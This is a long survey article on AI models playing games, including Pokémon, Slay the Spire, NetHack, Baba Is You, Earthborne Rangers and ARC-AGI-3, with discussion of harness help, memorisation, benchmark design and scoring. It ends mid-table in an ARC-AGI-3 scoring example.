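In August 2025 GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. These steps are turns taken by the model, although the article treats them as paces walked by the character.

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 173 hours for Gemini 3 Pro without naming the game. The only game the paper credits to that model elsewhere is Crystal, but an observer of the streams put the model's Crystal run at about 424.5 hours. Both figures could be right if they are measured to different points in the game, because Crystal continues into a second region after the Elite Four.

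| Model | Game | Reported figure | Main help from the harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | 406.5 hours | Text map, tile data, prepared helpers, critic |
| GPT-5 | Red | 6,470 steps | Location, party data, tile colours, goal tracker, notepad; the model built its own map |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Probably Crystal | 173 hours | Tools for running code and defining its own helpers |

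No formula converts steps into hours. All these harnesses froze the game while the model thought, so the hours mostly measure how fast the model and its servers were. A model that takes 5,000 steps at two minutes each needs 167 hours, while one that takes 15,000 steps at 30 seconds each needs only 125. Even in a shared unit, the figures would be hard to compare, because the games, harnesses and finishing points differ and each figure comes from a single run.

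Comparisons within one project are better. The drop from o3 to GPT-5 probably reflects a real improvement, although changes to the harness could account for some of it. Zhang also streamed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the same game, as he describes in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. A race like that can show how the two Gemini models compare with each other, but not how either compares with GPT or Claude. Nobody ran all three families through a full game on one harness, because it cost too much and each stream's developer had free access to only one company's models.

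### The PokéAgent Challenge

Researchers at Princeton, the University of Texas at Austin and other institutions set up the PokéAgent Challenge to allow such comparisons. It ran as a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, attracted more than 100 teams, and continues as a public benchmark. One track tests battles between two players, and the other is a speedrun, a race to finish part of a game.

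The speedrun covers the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader, and divides it into 15 milestones. Entrants get the screen and limited data about their Pokémon, but no data on puzzle states, moving obstacles or items. The game keeps running while the model thinks, so slow reasoning lengthens the run. Entrants brought their own harnesses. To compare models, the organisers separately ran five on the same harness, which included route-finding, a knowledge store and helpers for battles, puzzles and checking progress.

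Of 22 teams with valid entries, six reached the end.

| Player | Method | Time (h:min:s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best human speedrunner | Human play | 0:18:00 |
| Heatz | Scripts written by a language model, then reinforcement learning | 0:40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning | 1:14:43 |
| Average human | Human play | 1:22:05 |
| Anthonys | Language model with a route-finding program | 1:29:17 |
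| Deepest | Language model with tools and a guidebook | 2:04:29 |
| Organisers' harness | Gemini 3 Flash | About 2:24:00 on average |

The best entry that relied on a language model during play was only about seven minutes slower than the average person. But its harness read walkable tiles from the game's memory, computed the routes, and switched between prompts for seven phases of the game. Deepest's harness used only tiles the model had already seen, but it still supplied much of the solution through a guidebook that specified which starting Pokémon to choose and included pictures of important buildings.

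The models still differed widely when they all used the organisers' harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed every milestone, but its times ranged from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest on average, although it needed more actions than Gemini 3 Pro. Because the clock never stopped, a quick model could make more mistakes without falling behind, so the ranking by time reflects both speed and judgement.

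### Specialists against general models

Heatz, the winner, used a language model mainly before the race. The model broke the route into small goals, each with a test for success, and wrote a script for each. When a script failed, the model read a log and revised the script. Heatz then trained neural networks to imitate the working scripts and improved them with reinforcement learning. The networks found shorter routes, avoided unnecessary battles and moved through menus faster. They could also act without writing out their reasoning. Deepest's language model took 649 steps, compared with 1,608 for Heatz, but finished more than an hour later.

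This speed is weak evidence of general ability, because the system had practised the route on which it competed. The Hamburg team trained several small networks for different parts of the route and joined them. When it tried to transfer what a network had learned, most attempts helped only with very basic navigation.

Specialists also won the battling track, which used Pokémon Showdown, a simulator in which players choose moves at the same time and cannot see the opponent's full team. The organisers ranked entrants with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player $i$ a strength $s_i$ and estimates the chance of beating player $j$ as

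$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A player with strength 3 should therefore beat a player with strength 1 in three out of four battles. Thirteen of the 16 qualifying places went to teams that extended the organisers' reinforcement-learning systems. One of these systems won one tournament, and the other was won by Foul Play, a search program that guesses the opponent's hidden information and searches ten or more turns ahead on promising lines of play.

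Time limits put the language models at a disadvantage unrelated to strategy. Some ran out of time, and others switched to simpler fallback methods when the clock was low. The organisers later added a ladder with much longer time limits. Their finding that specialists were ahead in 2025 is solid for battles under the original, shorter limits, but it does not measure the gap in reasoning.

Karten and colleagues also argue that battling measures something standard AI benchmarks miss. Two underlying factors explained 91% of the variation in models' scores on 49 other benchmarks, but only 27% of the variation in their battle ratings. They call battling nearly orthogonal, or unrelated, to those benchmarks. That seems too strong, because the closest single benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the battle ratings, and the comparison covered only 16 models, all playing through a harness.

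They reported that models without a harness completed effectively 0% of the speedrun, and claimed that any progress required one. Two months later, *Continual Harness*, with the same lead author, reported the 98% result for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a longer set of Emerald milestones. The minimal harness in that experiment had no prepared helpers, route-finder or stored memory, but it did provide the local text map. The 0% figure therefore applies to the particular models and setup tested, and an elaborate harness did not remain necessary for progress.

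## Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone

In mid-2026, two models finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 Game Boy Advance remake of Pokémon Red, from screenshots alone. A year earlier, frontier models working only from screenshots could hardly get past the opening of any game. Even the minimal harness that took Gemini 3.1 Pro through most of Pokémon Emerald included a text map of the character's surroundings.

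### The 2025 baseline

The best record of that earlier state is *VideoGameBench*, which Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues at Princeton released in May 2025. It tested models on ten games, mostly from the 1990s. The researchers kept three secret and made seven public: Doom II, Kirby's Dream Land, Link's Awakening, Civilization, The Need for Speed, The Incredible Machine and Pokémon Crystal. A model got the raw screen image and a short description of the aims and controls, and it could keep written notes. The rules banned overlays, hints and data from the game's memory. The games ran in real time, so an enemy could attack while the model was still processing an earlier frame.

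To score the runs, the researchers took images of each game's checkpoints from walkthrough videos on YouTube. A program compared every frame of play with these images to find the furthest checkpoint the model reached. The score was based on when that checkpoint appeared in the walkthrough, so a checkpoint six minutes into a two-hour video scored 5%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average score, 0.48%. Each reached one checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land, worth 4.8%, and scored zero on the other nine games. A model can make some progress and still score zero, because the first checkpoint may be some way into the game. But the researchers checked the runs by hand and found that no model had got past the very beginning of any game.

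A second version, VideoGameBench Lite, pauses the game while the model thinks. The top score was 1.6%, but for the two leading models this was the same Kirby checkpoint averaged over three games instead of ten. The pause helped a little. GPT-4o reached that checkpoint only in the paused version, and closer inspection showed that other models also did better. But slow answers can't have been the main problem, because Pokémon Crystal waits for the player, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on it at about the time it finished Pokémon Blue with Joel Zhang's elaborate harness.

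The mistakes were often basic. In Link's Awakening, every model located the exit at the bottom of the room but kept pressing down wherever the character was standing. In Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash used up its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead. GPT-4o overwrote its notes when it entered a new area, so it kept travelling between places it had already visited.

Nobody appears to have published VideoGameBench scores for newer models, so the 0.48% figure describes models from early 2025. Other results suggest that a current score would be much higher. *Game2Player* (2026) reports that the strongest proprietary models make about 60% progress on PlayerBench, a different benchmark of visual games. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished the 3D puzzle game Portal in about 24 hours for $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.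 According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra模型自主通关3D解谜游戏《传送门》* (2026), the game paused while the model thought, as in VideoGameBench Lite. But the model also received its character's position, which VideoGameBench's rules forbid.

### Two completions with few published details

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and said in the announcement that earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools, while Fable 5 beat it "with a minimal, vision-only harness". A time-lapse video shows the playthrough from start to finish. According to its caption, the model had no maps, navigation aids or extra game-state information.

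Anthropic did not publish the harness code, define "minimal", or report the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts. These omissions give little reason to doubt that Fable 5 finished the game, but they make it hard to judge how well it played. A model that wins on its first attempt is more dependable than one that wins once in 20 attempts, and finishing in 20,000 steps would show much better navigation than finishing in 200,000.

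OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also finished FireRed by the end of July. OpenAI says the run used a vision-only harness on the stream GPT_Plays_Pokemon, but again doesn't give the number of steps or the cost. GPT-5 had much more help when it finished Pokémon Red a year earlier.

The two FireRed runs greatly weaken the suspicion that models could finish Pokémon only because engineers had supplied the maps, found the routes or read the screen for them. That suspicion was reasonable in 2025, and the evidence against it is stronger because the two models came from rival companies. The models almost certainly still had some help with memory, because the game is so long.

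The phrase "vision-only" can also be misleading. Qingze Hu, a Pokémon fan who had built a simple harness, examined nine open-source programs that let language models play Pokémon. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu reports that only one showed the model nothing but screenshots, and that program had no memory and stopped after 100 turns. Some programs described as vision-only also gave the model coordinates from the game's memory, and one never sent the model the screenshot.

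### An independent run to the first badge

Hu's own harness has about 800 lines of code. On each turn, it sends Fable 5 one enlarged screenshot and the model's notes, and a check stops the run if the message contains anything else. The model can press buttons or rewrite its notes. Every 20 turns, the model writes a summary of recent play, which replaces the full history and the old images.

The prompt contains no hints about Pokémon, but it includes general advice to try something different after a few failures and to treat notes as guesses that need retesting. Hu added the rule about notes after a small model wrote that movement failed in every direction and trusted this for more than 1,800 turns. False notes had delayed earlier Claude models for days, so this rule may have helped a lot.

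The run on 13 July 2026 used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed because that was the copy Hu had. Fable 5 had chosen its first Pokémon by turn 78 and caught a second by turn 313. It won the first gym badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. When it reached the 2,000-turn limit, it was on Route 3 with a team of three Pokémon, and the total cost was $73.50.

Hu concluded that finishing the game from there was a question of budget. The run only weakly supports this, because it ended before Mt. Moon, Silph Co. and Victory Road, where earlier Claude models had got stuck. It confirms that Fable 5 can play the opening from screenshots, but the evidence for the rest of the game comes from Anthropic.

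The likely cost of a full game is also unclear. Hu estimated tens of thousands of turns and a cost in the low thousands of dollars, based on a 25-hour human playthrough and an in-game clock that had advanced by only about 19 minutes. But scaling the run from 19 minutes to 25 hours gives about 158,000 turns and $5,800. Hu later judged that the same run had covered about 10% of the main story, which would imply 20,000 turns and $735.

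The emulator probably paused between actions, although Hu describes the game as running in real time while the model thought. The session lasted 6 hours and 45 minutes, and according to the prompt, the game advanced only when the model acted. Pausing matters little in Pokémon, which mostly waits for input, but it would make a comparison with the real-time games in VideoGameBench unfair.

### What Fable 5 remembered and what it worked out

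At turn 78, just after choosing Bulbasaur, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would choose Charmander and challenge it. It then planned to go north to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. Fable 5 did not receive the parcel until turn 219. The item's name had not yet appeared on screen when it wrote the plan, so the name must have come from its training.

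The logs contain many similar signs. The screen showed place names in Chinese, but the model's notes and reasoning used the official English ones, including 304 mentions of "Viridian". On Route 3, it recognised a minor opponent by his line about shorts and tried to recall which Pokémon he used. The logged reasoning is a summary and may not fully reflect how the model reached its decisions, but the early mention of the parcel is still strong evidence.

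Hu's prompt had told the model not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon, but Hu thinks no such instruction could work, because a model that followed it strictly would not even recognise a health bar. Fable 5 checked its memories against the screen, and waited to see the rival take Charmander before moving on. A person who had played the game years ago might do much the same. This is a sensible way to play, but we learn little from it about how the model would cope with a story it didn't know.

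The model still had to work out a good deal for itself. On Route 1, it walked into a ledge, followed it until it found a gap, and noted that ledges can be crossed only downwards. It may have remembered that rule, which any Pokémon guide would include, but it had to read the screen to find the gap. Later, when its main Pokémon was running low on moves, the model decided to avoid all battles until it reached the next Pokémon Center. It also chose not to use its last Poké Ball on a second Pikachu. Both decisions depended on the state of this particular game, which it could not have learned from a walkthrough.

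### The same model in other Pokémon games

Hu also ran Fable 5 on three other games, all in Chinese.

| Game | Turns | Progress | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FireRed | 2,000 | First badge at turn 1,785; reached Route 3 | $73.50 |
| Crystal | 763 | Never crossed Route 29, at the start of the game | Not reported |
| Sapphire | 2,000 | First badge at about turn 1,110; reached the second gym leader | $93.87 |
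| Team Rocket Edition | 2,000 | Middle of the first mission | $113.44 |

In Crystal, the model started over several times and failed to cross Route 29 on all three attempts. Hu's explanation is that it remembered this region only in outline, whereas it knew FireRed almost line by line. That is doubtful, because Crystal is also famous. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) quizzed frontier models on how to progress through Red and Crystal, and the answers were nearly perfect for both games. Fable 5 also knew that it had to go west to Cherrygrove City, but it got stuck among the ledges on the way, where knowing the plot is little help.

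Crystal is the only game in both Hu's experiments and VideoGameBench. Fable 5's attempt would probably have scored at most about 1% on the benchmark, no better than the models of 2025. One failed session in Chinese doesn't invalidate the completed FireRed run, but it shows how uneven vision-only play could still be in 2026.

The Sapphire run went much better. Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports the same kind of recall. Before entering a wood, the model predicted a fight and a scene with a researcher. Yet the model's notes called the game Ruby, the companion version, throughout.

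Before this run, Hu changed the harness to let the model choose what to record and removed the advice to keep button sequences short. The average number of button presses per turn rose from 3.3 to 4.3. Hu attributes most of the faster progress to these two small changes, though the different game may also have helped. If such small edits can save hundreds of turns, describing a harness only as "minimal" omits important details.

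Hu also chose a less familiar game, a fan-made modification of FireRed released in January 2026, in which the player joins the villains. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu estimates that Fable 5 covered 40 to 60 minutes of human play in 2,000 turns, compared with 2.5 to 3 hours in FireRed. The model learned from some of its mistakes. For example, after losing to another recruit, it wrote a battle plan, trained its team and won the rematch.

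Finding its way was much harder. At turn 456, the model stood in front of a building it tentatively identified as a Pokémon Center, then walked past. More than 1,100 turns later, a character gave it an errand there, but it went back to its starting base instead. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing at the building's location. It used the word "blocked" 905 times, up from 264 in FireRed. Only 11% of frames were repeats, up from 8% in FireRed, so it was mostly wandering rather than standing still.

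Hu treats the difference between the two runs as a rough measure of how much memorised walkthroughs help. But the modified game begins in a difficult warehouse maze, so some of the difference must come from the map. The game also wasn't entirely new to the model. Fable 5 remembered that the warehouse in the original FireRed had doors with passwords, and the rules of battle and movement were largely familiar.

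*GameBoyWorlds* includes a similar comparison with a smaller model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. The harness built its own maps and notes but read nothing from the game's memory. In Pokémon Red, the agent got its first Pokémon, won a battle and was on its way to deliver Oak's Parcel within 100 turns. In Pokémon Brown, a fan-made game, the player has to meet the professor in the next town. The agent searched the houses in the starting town, got stuck in a loop and never received a Pokémon. It also failed to get one in Pokémon Prism, another fan-made game. Frontier models knew less than 30% of the steps needed to complete these two games.

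The FireRed completions contradict the conclusion by Ashok and colleagues that even frontier models cannot play through games like Pokémon without human-designed aids. Their study tested smaller models such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their comparison of Red and Brown is still useful because it shows that the same agent did well when it knew where the story began and failed when it had to find out.

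### A test with altered maps

Hu plans to use a version of FireRed that keeps the familiar graphics and rules but rearranges the geography. If Viridian City lay east of the starting town instead of north, a model relying on memory would go the wrong way and have to notice its mistake. The designer would also need to move important items and characters. Otherwise the model could still follow the plot from memory and would only have to find where each place had moved.

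People should also play both versions, to check that the new map is not simply harder. Suppose Fable 5 took 1,800 turns to win the first badge on the original map and 5,400 on the altered one, while newcomers to Pokémon took about three hours on either. Most of the model's extra turns would then probably come from being unable to use its knowledge of the original map. Testers would need several runs on each version to be confident of this, with the same published harness and a turn limit set in advance. Each round of testing should also use new maps, because players could soon write guides to a single altered map, and developers could train on it.

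Even then, the model would have learned how Pokémon works in training. To test whether it can discover rules, a designer could also change them, for example by making fire attacks strong against water, and count how many battles the model loses before it stops playing by the original rules.

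## New releases and games with random layouts

Rearranging Pokémon's maps would take a designer a lot of work. Some games offer similar protection against memorised walkthroughs without that work, either because they came out after the model's training data ends or because they generate new content for each playthrough. Both are true of the card game Slay the Spire 2. Within about half a year, frontier models went from struggling to win at all in that game and its predecessor to winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting.

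### What a model can still know beforehand

Models may have memorised published tests. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) cites studies that found 25 to 50% of evaluation datasets in training data.

A new release avoids that risk, but it is rarely new in every respect. A sequel usually keeps most of its predecessor's rules, and even an original game follows the conventions of its genre, such as health bars, locked doors and bosses. The protection is also temporary, because players soon publish guides. A model with internet access can read them immediately, and the next model may be trained on them.

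Random content keeps a game unfamiliar for longer. In the Slay the Spire games, the player climbs a tower, fights monsters by playing cards, and adds new cards to the deck. A deck of 25 different cards has 53,130 possible five-card hands, before counting the enemies, the route and the rewards. A guide can still explain which cards work well together, because each card has the same effect in every game.

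Luck also makes a single win hard to interpret. If a model wins each game with probability $p$, its chance of winning at least once in $n$ games is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that wins one game in five has an 89% chance of winning at least once in ten attempts. Someone who posts a video of that win without mentioning the losses has shown that the model can win, but not how often it wins.

### A new character and an old one

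Slay the Spire 2 came out in early access in March 2026. In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026), a player with more than 200 hours in the original describes testing Claude on the sequel soon after its release. A mod turned everything a player would see into text, the prompt described the rules, and Claude could keep notes within a run and between runs.

The first character was the Necrobinder, who is new to the sequel and fights alongside a skeleton named Osty. Damage that gets past the player's block hits Osty first. One starting card also deals extra damage equal to Osty's health, so building up Osty improves both defence and attack. This was explained in the game text every turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then Opus 4.6 played four runs between them, and neither beat the boss of the first act. They treated Osty as a background detail and never wrote down what confused them or tried to test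 it.

Opus 4.6 did much better as the Ironclad, a character from the original game, and reached the boss of the second act. This new boss started a countdown from four and gave the player cards that could each delay it by one turn. The description was ominous but vague about what would happen at zero. Opus held the cards back to see what would happen, and it died four turns later.

A handful of runs is too few to measure how much the original game's rules helped, especially because the Ironclad is a simpler character. But prior knowledge clearly affected how Claude played, and sometimes made it play worse. Claude kept refusing new cards because it wanted a small deck. That is reasonable late in a run, but early on it left Claude with cards too weak to survive.

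### From a single win to a win rate

By July, the results were better. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol won the daily challenge of Slay the Spire 2 in a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School. The model played in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The research group Epoch AI also streamed the model beating the original Slay the Spire using Codex's computer-use feature, which lets a model operate a computer through its ordinary interface.

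Both are single demonstrations. OpenAI does not report the number of attempts, compare either result with human play, or say whether the model could look up advice online. The daily challenge is the more interesting of the two because randomness is the only limit on memorisation in the original game. Even so, the wins were a large advance on 2025, when one agent playing from screen images and mouse actions cleared 13 of a tower's roughly 50 floors, according to *AlphaDefect* (2026).

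Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark provided repeated measurements in October. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that models went from struggling to win to the 90% figure in six months. A win rate that high is much stronger evidence than a video of one win, because luck could hardly account for so many wins.

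The lower rate at the hardest setting suggests that the models had learned to play competently but not expertly. Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, reports on a study in which models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 played the original game at its highest difficulty. They struggled late in a run because they played too safely. A player who avoids risks early may end up with a deck that cannot beat the stronger enemies later.

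Programs trained only for Slay the Spire 2 do not obviously do better than the general-purpose models in SpireClimb. *AlphaDefect* describes a set of these programs that won about 80% of games at the lowest difficulty and 8.05% of 12,800 games at Ascension 10, a high difficulty. The setups differ too much to rank the programs against the models, but the models reach similar win rates even though, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, they did not play the game thousands of times in training.

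Playing enough games to measure a win rate takes a long time. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), a language model needed a median of 395 decisions and 2.2 hours per game, even though the harness gave it the game state as text and numbered its legal moves. At that pace, 100 games played one after another would take about nine days.

GPT-6 Astra has also done well at Balatro, another card game with random draws. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* reports that a bot built on the model repeatedly beat one of the game's hardest challenges, using Python tools for the arithmetic.

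Strategy games such as Civilization also combine known rules with random content, because the world map changes from game to game. *AlphaDefect* mentions CivBench, which tests language-model agents with tools on long games of Civilization VI.

### NetHack with the source code open

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, generates most of its levels at random, and a character who dies is normally gone for good. To win, or "ascend", the player must fetch an amulet from deep in the dungeon and carry it back up and out. NetHack is one of six environments in BALROG, a benchmark for language-model agents, according to *GVGAI-LLM* (2025).

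Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that GPT-6 Astra ascended in NetHack on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 game turns on a public server. As far as Kenny could determine, no language-model agent had done this before. The model came close on its first attempt and succeeded on its third. Three attempts are too few to estimate a win rate, and the result is not a BALROG score because the model used its own harness and reference material.

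Kenny had spent months on the problem and in January had expected a win to require a carefully handcrafted harness. Instead, Astra built the harness itself, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The harness gave Astra the terminal's text with some added structure, let it send several key presses at once, handled tedious tasks with code, and stored Astra's memory in files.

Astra could also consult NetHack's source code, which contains the game's exact rules, so the run did not test whether the model could discover them. But Kenny notes that knowing the rules is far from enough, since a model can explain a monster's abilities well and then fail to use that knowledge in a fight. Kenny knows the game well enough to build agents for it but has never won it.

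### Baba Is You and changing the rules

Baba Is You, a puzzle game from 2019, has fixed levels and many published solutions, which a model could have memorised. It is still useful as a test because, unusually, the rules are written on the board in blocks of text, and the player can change them by pushing the words around.

In the level "Where do I go?", a wall surrounds the player's character, Baba. Three blocks spell WALL IS STOP, which makes the wall solid. If Baba pushes one of the words out of line, the rule disappears and Baba can walk through the wall. The player can then form FLAG IS WIN and go to the flag. Alternatively, the player can form WALL IS WIN, so that touching the wall completes the level.

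Pokémon has switches that open and close barriers, but a wall always blocks the character and the player cannot change what counts as winning. A model can treat these rules as fixed while it looks for a route. In Baba Is You, pushing a single word block can change which moves are possible, what an object does, or what the goal is. The model has to plan which rules to change as well as where to go, and stop relying on a rule it has just undone. However, it may already know from training that the words control the game, rather than having to discover this by playing.

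This used to be very difficult for language models. *Baba Is AI* (Cloos et al., 2024) found that GPT-4o and two Gemini 1.5 models failed badly when they had to change and combine rules. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 could finish only the first level.

In July 2026, *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, by Migdał and Grabowski, tested 15 models on the first eight levels, with three attempts per level. The models received the board as text and could move, undo, restart or display the level. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each succeeded in all 24 of their attempts.

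The next stage, the Lake, was harder. Migdał and Grabowski ran only models that had solved all eight opening levels, gave them one attempt per level, and effectively removed the 60-minute time limit. They also changed the harness, because the original one discarded the models' reasoning between turns. Migdał (2026), in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*, added newer models in August. These are some of the combined results:

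| Model | Lake levels solved, of 15 | Total time | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 2 h 36 min | $53.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 6 h 46 min | $61.96 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14 | 9 h 11 min | $55.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 | 9 h 16 min | $31.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 | 22 h 7 min | $8.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 | 9 h 7 min | $107.76 |

(The July post counts 14 Lake levels, so the best models' score there is 13.) With one attempt per level, a difference of one or two levels means little. Opus 4.8, for example, failed the first Lake level but solved much later ones. The models also used different harnesses, which could affect their time and cost. But every model failed the bonus level Sunken Temple, so that level was probably too hard for them at the time.

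For a human comparison, Migdał and Grabowski timed a recording of the streamer Vinny, who played the game on its release day. Vinny solved most Lake levels in under three minutes and was about four times as fast as Fable 5 and 13 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. He also solved the bonus level, which neither model did. The comparison includes only one person, and it somewhat favors him because he played the levels in order and could apply what he had learned, whereas the models started each level afresh.

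Unsuccessful models often didn't balance thinking with trying things out. Some Claude runs tried to solve a whole level in their reasoning without making a move, and Fable 5's only failed run ended when it reached its reasoning limit. Gemini 3.5 Flash did the opposite, averaging 111 turns per attempt on the opening levels, compared with six for Fable 5, and cost more than twice as much.

The models seem to have made little use of published solutions. They recognised Baba Is You from the board, although the task never named it. Migdał and Grabowski used Fable 5 to check all 522 winning runs for signs of memorised solutions. They found only one run in which the model had recalled a walkthrough. It was for the wrong level, and the model then won by ordinary search. This kind of check can miss knowledge that a model uses without mentioning it, but models that had memorised the solutions would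 hardly need hours to find them. None of the models tried to look up a solution online, although the test software allowed it. General knowledge of the game was more useful, such as the fact that an object that is both YOU and WIN completes the level immediately.

### Learning an obscure game by playing it

A single attempt cannot show whether a model improves with practice. Epoch AI tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well, although it is not new and its rules are published.

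Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current setup, in which a model plays the same five-day opening segment ten times. Its score, out of 21 objectives, is the better of its last two games. The model has the rulebook, a card lookup tool, a map, a route-finding tool and its own notes. Each ten-game run is usually repeated five times.

In July, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Ou and Burnham, 2026) reported little evidence of models learning from experience. Epoch AI later measured learning more directly by comparing a model's score after ten games with its score when it had only two and had to do well immediately. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with the longer practice in one setup, and other frontier models completed two or three more.

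Epoch AI also recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game, two of whom dropped out. They played through a similar text interface and had up to 60 hours. By September, when GPT-6 Astra was released, frontier models scored above the median human on average and occasionally matched the best.

Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that summarises that researcher's reports. The card let it avoid much of the planning around fatigue and travel that the benchmark was meant to test. The best human player had also exploited the card, while earlier models had used it without realising its full potential. Epoch AI then banned it, which makes sense for a benchmark meant to measure broader strategy, but finding the trick was a good example of learning how an unfamiliar game works.

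Scores also depended on when the harness summarised the history. In an earlier comparison, summarising at 250,000 tokens rather than near the limit of the context window raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Fable 5's by 11.9. This setting alone could therefore change a score by two or three objectives, about as much as most frontier models gained from eight extra games of practice.

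## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions, and the first scores

ARC-AGI-3 players have to discover both the rules and the goal by playing, whereas Epoch AI gives the model a rulebook for Earthborne Rangers. The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark on 25 March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans score 100% and frontier AI scores 0.26%. This comparison is misleading because the human figure means that at least two people finished every game, while the AI figure measures how far a model got and how few moves it needed.

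### What the player sees

The benchmark has 135 games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so a model can take any amount of time between moves.

In the public game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to use them to recreate a small picture at the top left of the screen. The game has no instructions, so a newcomer must try the keys to see what they do and guess that the picture is the goal.

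Players must clear each level to reach the next. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new elements. The designers required at least six levels per game. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent for unfamiliar environments, reports 183 levels across the 25 public games, or about seven per game.

In the foundation's official tests, the model gets no tools. It also receives each grid as text, according to OpenAI, whereas people see a coloured picture.

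### How the designers kept the games unfamiliar

The designers wanted the games to require only core knowledge, psychologists' term for basic intuitions that don't depend on education. Players can assume that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclose a space, that things may fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games avoid words, numbers, familiar symbols and conventions such as green for "go", so most of what a language model has read is of little use.

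Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the benchmark. To compare two of their own games, the designers looked at the programs needed to solve them. Suppose each game takes a 100-line program. If a single program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both, the games probably have too much in common.

The designers also had software play at random for up to a million moves to check that luck would not clear the later levels. They were less strict about tutorial levels. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that random play clears the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries, so clearing a first level is weak evidence that a model has understood a game.

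The foundation divided the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. Another 55 are semi-private and used to test frontier models through their developers' APIs, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through outside servers. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for the foundation's competition.

The private games use a wider range of mechanics than the public ones and are harder for both people and models. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of grid puzzles, took the opposite approach, with about ten public tasks for every private one. Developers could train on the public tasks, and the foundation came to believe that frontier models had learned the format.

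In a test on ARC-AGI-2, which represents colours as numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor the benchmark. This strongly suggests that ARC tasks were well represented in its training data. It doesn't show that Google trained for the test on purpose, and the foundation leaves that open.

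For similar reasons, the foundation keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. To show how little such a score can mean, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

### Scoring by the number of moves

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. It counts only actions that affect the game, so reasoning is free. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the agent takes $a_l$, the level score is

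$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

An unfinished level scores zero. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Each level's weight is its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. The first fraction limits the score to the weighted share of levels completed, so fast play on early levels cannot make up for missing later ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

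Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions, and an agent gets stuck on the fourth.

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
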